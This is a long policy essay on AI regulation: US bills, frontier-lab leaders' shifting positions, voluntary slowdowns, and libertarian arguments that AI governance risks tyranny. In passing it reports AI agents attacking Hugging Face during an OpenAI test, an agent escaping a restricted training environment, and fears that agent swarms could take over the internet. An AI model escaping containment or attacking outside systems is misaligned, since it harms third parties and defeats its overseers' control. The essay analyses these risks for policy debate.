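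Neither party can pass its preferred version alone. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, reports bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

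States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. Investors will then have to choose between uniform rules and weaker ones, a choice they could avoid while Washington seemed likely to regulate less than California. If they still want a single national rule when Congress is considering a strict one, they probably do care about uniformity, but if they start defending the right of states to decide, they were probably hoping for weaker rules.

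## Technology leaders who fear catastrophe and distrust government regulation

A company's position on a bill rarely reveals what its chief executive believes about the danger of AI. A few technology leaders, however, have talked about AI catastrophe for years, even as their employers, their rivals and the president changed. Their records can prove that one person can both fear catastrophe and distrust regulation, and the dates may suggest which view came first, but so few cases can't show how common the combination is.

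### Sam Altman

Sam Altman feared AI before he had an AI company to promote. In early 2015, while he ran Y Combinator and months before he co-founded OpenAI, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which describes superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate the technology and suggested requiring a human to approve each round of a program's self-improvement. VentureBeat noted that Altman generally thought technology was regulated too much and was making an exception for AI.

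He also thought that competition could make AI safer. In an interview about the newly founded OpenAI, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, he said that many AIs would probably restrain the occasional bad actor, but that nobody could counteract a single AI far more powerful than anything else if it went wrong.

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, so companies would need approval before doing that work. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It also raised the idea of a yearly limit on how fast the best systems improve. Companies working below a high threshold would not need licences or audits.

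In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. Two years earlier, he had proposed to the Senate that powerful models be licensed. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2023 proposal exempted the models of the day and he may have had a much later kind of system in mind. But models had improved a great deal by 2025, which should have made a licence more urgent. OpenAI also had more competitors by then, and a new administration wanted fewer rules. Altman still seems to believe in the danger, so interests explain the change better than beliefs about risk do.

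Altman changed direction again in September 2026. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two days later, he posted that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company ended up with too much power (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*).

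On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, whose money had helped start Leading the Future 15 months earlier, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman's comment that this is "not a natural position for me", because he loves technological acceleration. If he meant it, his fear outweighed his predisposition toward acceleration.

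### Elon Musk

Elon Musk has been asking for a regulator even longer. At MIT in October 2014, he said AI was probably our biggest existential threat and that he leaned toward national or international oversight. In July 2017, he told a meeting of American governors that AI was a rare case where the government should act before a disaster, and that an agency should begin by learning what companies were doing. In March 2024, he estimated the chance that AI will end humanity at around 10% or 20%.

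Elon Musk's business decisions are hard to reconcile with his fear of AI catastrophe. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. A pause would have held OpenAI back while he built a rival, so he had a commercial reason to sign as well as a safety one.

In early 2025, while leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, Musk said that regulations should be removed by default and that the government could restore any it turned out to need. That approach would make no sense for AI if, as he had told the governors, waiting for the harm means acting too late. But he seems to make an exception for catastrophe. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but criticized other parts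 as harmful to innovation. Musk made a similar distinction in the United States, where he backed SB 1047 and xAI later sued over state laws unrelated to extinction.

He replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he named no policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model doesn't prevent harm from its use inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of the company's own tests, so delaying their public release would not have prevented the attack.

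International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Musk also sells data center capacity to Anthropic. He loses nothing by agreeing with a customer in public, but a real slowdown might reduce what Anthropic buys from him.

### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei has recommended steadily stricter rules for AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, explains why he asked for so little at first. He cites an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated tradeoffs. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers of AI would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks, while transparency rules would produce the evidence for a better law later. He was still asking for a federal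 transparency standard in June 2025, when he opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

A year later he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking. He now compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that qualified outsiders should test the models for dangers in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and that the government should be able to block a model that fails. He still wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The same essay warns that a government could use AI for surveillance or to build an army of drones that would obey unlawful orders.

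On other subjects, Amodei resembles the founders in the 2017 survey. He worries more about drug regulators delaying medicines developed with AI than about them overlooking the risks, and he suggests that taxes on companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. His values could explain both views but not his wish to let the government block an AI model, which is much easier to explain by how dangerous he thinks such models are.

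In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behavior from the weaker models of that time. He believes they could learn a lot from today's models, so even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

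His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, a Bulgarian report on the essay, says they could publish their main findings without the company editing them. The second step needs government help because competition law can stop rivals from agreeing to slow down together. For the third, Amodei listed possible agreements in order of increasing difficulty, from a ban on plainly dangerous uses to a general slowdown or pause, which he thought very unlikely in the near future.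 Most of the plan therefore depends on governments, though only companies have to act at the start.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, hours before Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. The table compares the two. The details of Amodei's principles come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and those of Altman and Brockman's proposal come from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

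| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards that laboratories share | A federal law, which states could exceed in most areas |
| Condition for going further | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | Safety and security that match the model's capabilities |
| AI that improves AI | No separate rule | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successor |
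| Who checks | Not stated | A government agency or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Consequence of a breach | Not stated | Authorities could block training, internal use or release |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's plan also doesn't say where the first limit should be. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Companies could hardly enforce a shared limit on that basis. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, so the essay's silence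 about government doesn't mean that Altman had given up on regulation.

### Vitalik Buterin and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has no frontier AI laboratory to protect, put the probability of doom from AI at around 10% in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He also feared the usual remedies, because a body strong enough to control AI everywhere might become a tyranny, and a single laboratory allowed to develop it for everyone's safety might end up ruling everyone else.

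Buterin's answer was "d/acc", a play on "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Clean indoor air and quick vaccines would make an engineered virus less deadly, and more secure software would make hacking harder. People who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority to protect them.

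This program would do good even if AI never became dangerous, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which laboratory will misbehave. But it depends on the defenses being ready in time, and installing air filters in every public building could take decades, while Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. Some threats may also have no decentralized defense, such as an AI that can outwit the people who run the defenses.

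Buterin addressed the problem of speed in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He preferred liability rules, but if those proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Each large AI chip would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep working. The signatures would cover all such chips at once, so the bodies could not spare a favorite company or punish an enemy. This power is far more drastic than any in the FRONTIER Act, but Buterin, who distrusts authority, designed it to leave officials almost no discretion. The scheme still depends on regulation, because governments would have to agree to it and make chip manufacturers comply.

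Buterin holds much of his wealth in a technology promoted as decentralized, which could lead him to overrate decentralized solutions. That might explain why he favors d/acc, but not why he would put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

### A real danger and a bad regulator

A person who fears AI can consistently oppose a rule that would barely reduce the danger. Suppose one founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a licensing agency would prevent one catastrophe in 20. For that founder, the agency lowers the risk by one percentage point. A second founder puts the chance at only 4% but expects the agency to halve it, a reduction of two points. The second founder is less afraid but has twice as much reason to support the agency. If the first also sees a 2% chance of the agency being used to impose tyranny, opposing it may be the reasonable choice.

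Different reasons for distrusting regulators call for different remedies. If officials know too little, as Amodei believed in 2024, a law can rely on outside testers or liability instead. If companies capture the regulator, more expertise won't help, because the experts often come from those companies. Letting evaluators publish their findings matters more. If officials might abuse their power, a fear that is even stronger in the investor Peter Thiel, legislators can define that power narrowly. Amodei would limit it to four dangers, and Buterin would make it all or nothing.

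All of these remedies still require someone who can force companies to comply. A person who takes the danger seriously but rejects every form of compulsion has to rely on companies to restrain themselves.

### Whether voluntary restraint survives competition

The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals and makes the world hardly any safer, because the rivals carry on. Even if every company would prefer a slower race, none may slow down if they can't see whether the others have. OpenAI describes this problem in its November essay, saying that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

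Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, once contained a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is close to what the argument about competition predicts.

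One can defend such changes. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) described companies' safety commitments as early, often vague versions that the companies should try out and revise like a new product. That is a sensible way to learn, but rivals can't rely on a promise that a company may revise when it becomes expensive, so it does little to persuade them to slow down too.

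In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies delayed work on their models without any law requiring it, which fits the theory less neatly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident led to the decision, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

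Six weeks is a meaningful delay if, as Amodei says, the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Anthropic itself announced two new models on November 9, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports, although it postponed others that had not met its standards. OpenAI's pause followed a failure that any company would have had to investigate, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay.

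Anthropic was probably also the company best placed to wait. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. The February policy allows for a pause by a company with a large lead, and we can't infer from a delay by the leader what the same company would do in third place.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how far a company will go without a legal requirement. Part of it may be caution about an untested rule, but Anthropic is presumably also worried about its rivals.

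Companies can also deliver less than they promised. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also quotes the view of Amodei, the leader who has most visibly restrained his company, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

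### Are the warnings marketing?

A warning that a product could take over the internet is also a claim that the product is very powerful. Quartz described an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". Karpf points out that by September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. It raised $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced the training delay, and the shares rose 15.9% that day.

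The rise in the share price complicates both sides' arguments. If investors reward caution, a delay is less of a sacrifice than it seems, but restraint also puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage than critics of voluntary action suppose. Investors may instead have been reacting to a passage in the same essay that advertised Claude better than any warning could. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

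The timeline is evidence against the charge that these leaders invented their fears to sell AI. Altman and Musk warned about AI before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on its risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Buterin has no AI model to sell. Altman told Fortune in September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. But a company may repeat a sincere warning more often once it helps with hiring. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and he regards this as a way to make other companies copy them.

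The charge of regulatory capture is aimed at the rules, not the warnings. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to shut AI down.

Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so Argil would have no direct duties unless it trained such models itself. Regulatory capture most threatens a future rival that has raised enough money to reach the frontier but doesn't yet have a compliance department. A mandatory 60-day wait could be harder for that company than for Anthropic, which can rely on revenue from its existing products in the meantime. OpenAI's plan carries a different risk, because laboratories would agree among themselves on a limit measured by a score that OpenAI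 favors.

Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals. He wants authorities to be able to block Anthropic's own models, including those it uses only internally. He wants states to remain free to add stricter rules, and he argues that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company designing a law to suit itself would ask for the opposite on all three points. But none of this had become law by the end of November, and a company risks little by asking for a burdensome rule that Congress may never pass. Anthropic's October draft bill was more favorable to the company than the principles its chief executive published a month later, since it would have allowed authorities to block a model only in narrow circumstances and would have overridden some state laws.

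A sincere person can also propose a rule that happens to protect an incumbent. Whatever Amodei really feels, legislators can ask who would write the tests, whether a new company could pass them at a reasonable cost, and whether evaluators would have to answer to the companies they evaluate.

### Leaders who see no need to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg has doubted these fears for about as long as Musk has voiced them. In July 2017 he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and said Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

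Zuckerberg's position is coherent if each company can judge its own models and the harm from a mistake stays limited. Meta's delay shows that a company can be careful with a product without fearing extinction. But it doesn't resolve the worry about competition, because a company that delays one launch can still race to train the next model. Zuckerberg's low estimate of the danger and his company's interest in fewer rules could each explain his position, and his record doesn't show which one does. Altman's record is more useful here because he seems to have kept his fear while changing his advice to Congress.

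### Famous leaders and ordinary founders

These five people are famous partly because they run or founded enormous companies, and journalists pay more attention to a billionaire who fears his own product than to one who doesn't. We therefore can't infer from them how many founders fear AI, or from Le Pogam's reaction what start-up founders think.

Four of the five also lead companies that train frontier models, so unlike other founders they can delay a training run, invite evaluators in or negotiate with the White House. For them, a rule on frontier AI is a matter of both conscience and business strategy, and they have staff to help them word their opinions. The typical founder in the 2017 survey may fear AI as much as Amodei does, but senators have not asked such founders for their views.

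## The libertarian case that governing AI is more dangerous than AI

Vitalik Buterin would let international bodies shut down most of the world's AI chips, as long as they could not choose whose. Others who distrust government, including the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and several scholars with libertarian or free-market views, doubt that anyone can make such a power safe. They argue that a government able to stop AI could do more harm than AI.

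### Peter Thiel's two disasters

Thiel co-founded the data analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In a June 2025 interview he said that people's default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance", and that a future world ruler would take power by talking about Armageddon nonstop. Lonsdale quotes both remarks approvingly in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. d'Ancona's hostile column, *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, quotes Thiel calling one-world rule another type of "bad singularity".

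Thiel calls this ruler the Antichrist. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them in Rome the following March, according to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Attendees of one San Francisco lecture told Au-Yeung (2025), a Wall Street Journal reporter, that Thiel believes fearing or regulating technology would hasten the Antichrist's arrival. Modi, who writes on Substack, quotes Thiel naming the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, as examples of people who prepare the way for the Antichrist.

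*The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, is about Pope Benedict XVI and a rival theologian. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, though Lichtenberg also finds a portrait of an AI regulator in it. The interview and the lectures are better evidence of Thiel's views on AI rules.

Thiel doesn't claim that AI is safe. Peter Robinson, who interviewed him for the Hoover Institution, summed up his position as a concern that everyone worries about Armageddon, including from AI, while too few worry about world government. His summary is quoted in *EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The argument doesn't depend on Christian belief, since an atheist can fear a permanent world dictator just as much.

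Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a fair reason to suspect Thiel's motives, but Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a much more precise version of Thiel's argument in 2008. Of today's leading AI developers, only the older companies existed then.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out the most careful case for the powers these writers fear. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need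 several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but physicists did not know that when they began their research.

He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution reliably settles the gravest conflicts between states, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

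AI could be a black ball in more than one way. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first. An open-weight model that could show any user how to make a deadly virus would be more like the homemade bomb.

Bostrom considers "preventive policing" as a defense against homemade weapons, with the power to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI software watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that this system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also considers a global authority strong enough to compel all dangerous states, though a single dominant superpower could in theory do the same. Either remedy might have to exist before the danger appeared, because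 building it could take years and there might be only days of warning.

Bostrom admits that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the first ruler who chose to use it. He calls his argument one reason to build it, but he declines to weigh that reason against the others and doesn't say that the world should go ahead. He suggests starting with narrow measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics attack Bostrom for positions he only analyzes, and adds that very good vaccines could also protect people from an engineered virus.

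Others question whether the world is becoming so vulnerable. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another forum post, points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But Bostrom's worst cases need only a few such people if the weapon is cheap enough. The economist Robin Hanson was also skeptical that vulnerability is increasing and warned against relying too heavily on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

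### Enforcement needs surveillance and control of computing

The first libertarian argument concerns how a government would enforce a limit on AI:

1. A limit prevents catastrophe only if almost nobody can evade it.
2. AI is made of mathematics and code, which people can copy and use in secret.
3. The government can catch them only by watching what people do with computers.
4. Therefore, an effective limit requires mass surveillance and state control of computing.

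Andreessen made the claim about mathematics and code in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but thought a ban was hopeless because AI, unlike plutonium, is "the easiest material in the world to come by". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the passage on his blog and recommended the essay (Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world*, 2023).

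Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about a ban that a government succeeds in enforcing. He wrote that some policymakers were about to replace a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with the "very real" one of authoritarian control over computation and science. He thought there were less destructive ways to deal with frontier AI.

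Andreessen's contrast between AI and plutonium is weaker than he suggests. Code is easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialized chips, and California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A regulator can find the few companies that spend that much without inspecting personal computers. Publishing a safety plan, as the state's SB 53 requires, doesn't involve monitoring the public.

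The argument gets stronger once a dangerous model is on the internet. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so thousands of people could run a copy at home, and to stop them a government would need something like the surveillance that Thierer fears. The argument also gets stronger as training gets cheaper. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first need rare skills and equipment, and that screening the few people who have them could gain several years. A libertarian who took the danger seriously would therefore have a reason to prefer an early rule on large developers to a later one on everybody, although one who thought that governments never give up a power would draw the opposite conclusion.

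### A power that could stop AI might never give way

Caplan's argument is about what happens if enforcement succeeds. He made it in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

1. Some countries will refuse to limit AI, so a limit that works everywhere needs an authority that can compel them.
2. Totalitarians might gain control of that authority.
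3. A totalitarian world government would have no free countries beside it, so it could last almost indefinitely.
4. Therefore, preventing an AI catastrophe in this way risks a disaster of comparable size.

The most original part of Caplan's argument is his explanation of why such a government would last. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved, so he doesn't think the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because their systems didn't work. Their regimes softened after they died and their successors were unwilling to continue to accept such suffering. He thinks the main reason was that high officials could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries. A regime could cut itself off to keep its officials loyal, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might lose a war to them. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without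 that risk.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These figures imply that he gave a single world government at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 5%. He admits that the numbers involve a good deal of guesswork, but they show that he fears world government far more than strong national governments.

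Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not leave for another country (Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*). In an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he guessed that a world government would have a far lower than 50% chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two, but argued that even a small risk should make people hesitate.

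The argument is weakest in moving from a rule on AI to a world government. Caplan describes how environmental policy might lead to one. Countries tire of negotiating one treaty at a time, agree on a common policy, press the remaining countries to join, and set up an agency whose decisions affect so much of the economy that it grows into a political union. An AI agency could follow the same path. But countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons for decades without forming a world government, and Bostrom partly credits treaties with keeping the number of nuclear states to nine. Caplan himself says only that an environmental agency would make world government substantially more likely.

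Thierer's views don't fit easily with the fear of a world state either. According to R Street, he calls worldwide control of AI "unwise and unlikely to work", because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries develop the technology. If he is right, countries are unlikely to agree to controls that could produce a world tyranny, though a failed attempt at global control could still leave national governments with new powers over computing at home. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer also calls continuous communication and coordination among countries and developers essential, and he accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses of AI.

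None of these writers shows that a national or state law leads to a world state. California's SB 53 creates no international body and lets companies release their models. The FRONTIER Act would give the American government much more power, since the commerce secretary could suspend a model. But people could still compare the United States with other countries.

### Uncontrolled AI could also produce a tyranny

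Leaving AI ungoverned might not prevent tyranny. The sociologist James Hughes told researchers of catastrophic risk that governments are risky but that "there are also risks of anarchy" (Hughes, 2008, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*). One of those risks is that a company or country could use a large lead in AI to overpower everyone else. In September 2026, Altman named this as one of his two main fears.

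In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote to his chapter that modern communications made the leader very unlikely to keep its monopoly long enough to do so. The record of AI so far mostly supports Caplan, since, as Amodei says, the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI greatly sped up its own development, and several of those laboratories now say this has begun.

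Caplan's own theory also gives a reason to worry about AI. He thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the problem of disloyal successors, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters or medicine that keeps a dictator alive. AI systems that administered a country and always obeyed its ruler would solve that problem too. A dictator who had them would depend less on officials like those whose doubts ended Soviet rule.

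People who fear AI often also fear tyranny. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats lasting totalitarianism as a serious problem and cites Caplan's chapter. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rules on AI would make tyranny more or less likely.

### Rules entrench the strong

Andreessen's essay is best known for a comparison with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted it because it let them sell illegal liquor. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen calls people who sincerely spread panic about AI "Baptists" and those who take advantage of the panic "Bootleggers". The argument behind the comparison has these steps:

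1. Large companies can afford to follow complicated rules, and they help to write them.
2. Officials decide who gets permission and can favor the state's own projects.
3. Therefore, rules on AI leave the technology with a few large companies and the government.

This is the argument for Little Tech, except that the government also benefits. That matters to libertarians because a start-up can recover lost business more easily than a public can recover lost freedom. Caplan gives estimates for a different technology, cheap screening of embryos for personality. He puts the risk of lasting world totalitarianism at 3% if parents are free to choose, and at 10% if the government regulates the screening extensively. He reasons that parents want different things for their children, whereas a government might breed for obedience.

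The comparison with AI holds only in part. Many independent developers would probably build more varied systems than one ministry would, and that variety could protect people from a single point of view. But a family that chooses an unusual trait for its child doesn't put strangers' lives at risk. If one careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe, having more independent developers would raise the risk.

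Thiel warns about a state that watches everyone, but his company Palantir sells data analysis to governments. He could reply that he fears a single world government and is helping particular countries compete. Even so, a tool that makes it easier for a national government to watch people could also be used by a world government.

### Delay costs lives

Rules also have a cost if no government ever abuses them:

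1. More capable AI will cure diseases and prevent deaths.
2. Rules postpone those benefits.
3. The people who die in the meantime are certain to die, while the catastrophe may never happen.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to delay AI without strong evidence of danger.

Thiel's version is about stagnation more than medicine. According to *EA as Antichrist*, he argues that people in an economy that doesn't grow fight over a fixed pool of resources, and that AI seems to be the only technology likely to bring much growth soon, so people should accept more risk from it. Caplan applied similar reasoning to his own worst fear. He wrote that a dictator who never aged would threaten freedom, but that it would be "madness" to let everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk from the secret police in a thousand years.

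Whether delaying AI would save lives on balance depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. As a rough illustration, suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million annual deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.4% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Among people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction.

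Much therefore depends on what researchers could do with the extra year. Amodei, who hopes for the same medical progress, believes that a year or two of study would greatly reduce the danger. Someone who expects the laboratories to learn nothing in that time should count only the deaths that the delay would cause. The argument is also weak against rules that cause little delay, such as a duty to report accidents.

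### One comparison with two answers

A simple formula helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe without new governance, and *r* the share of that risk that governance would remove. Let *t* be the chance of lasting tyranny that governance would add, and *v* how bad that tyranny would be as a fraction of the catastrophe. Leaving other costs aside, governance is worth having when

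*p* × *r* > *t* × *v*

All the inputs in the table are invented.

| | A person who mainly fears AI | A person who mainly fears government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe (*p*) | 10% | 2% |
| Share of that risk removed (*r*) | 30% | 10% |
| Added chance of lasting tyranny (*t*) | 1% | 3% |
| Badness of tyranny (*v*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gain (*p* × *r*) | 3% | 0.2% |
| Loss (*t* × *v*) | 0.5% | 2.4% |
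| Worth having? | Yes | No |

If the person who mainly fears AI adopted any one of the other person's four estimates, governance would still be worth having, though the lower chance of catastrophe would leave only a small margin (0.6% against 0.5%). If they adopted that lower chance and any one of the other three estimates, governance would no longer be worth having.

The libertarian writers dispute different terms in the formula. Andreessen disputes *p*. He asked what testable hypothesis the predictions of doom rest on and what would prove them false (Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*). This is a good question, but it also applies to predictions of a thousand-year tyranny, and nobody can test Caplan's 25% either. Thierer disputes *r* because he doesn't expect rival powers to comply with a ban. Caplan's chapter supports a higher *t*. He also wonders whether an eternity of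 totalitarianism would be worse than extinction; if so, *v* would be greater than 1.

Caplan's estimates also give a way to check *t*. By his figures, the risk is about 25 percentage points higher under a single world government than in a world where the number of countries holds steady. To add 3 points, an AI rule would have to make world government about 12 points more likely. That seems possible for a treaty with its own inspectors and the power to punish countries, though still high. For a law like SB 53, the increase is surely close to zero, so a person could accept all of Caplan's numbers and still support a transparency rule.

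If uncontrolled AI might itself produce a dictator, a rule could reduce the chance of tyranny, which would make *t* negative. Governance would then be worth having on both counts, unless it caused too much delay or compliance cost too much.

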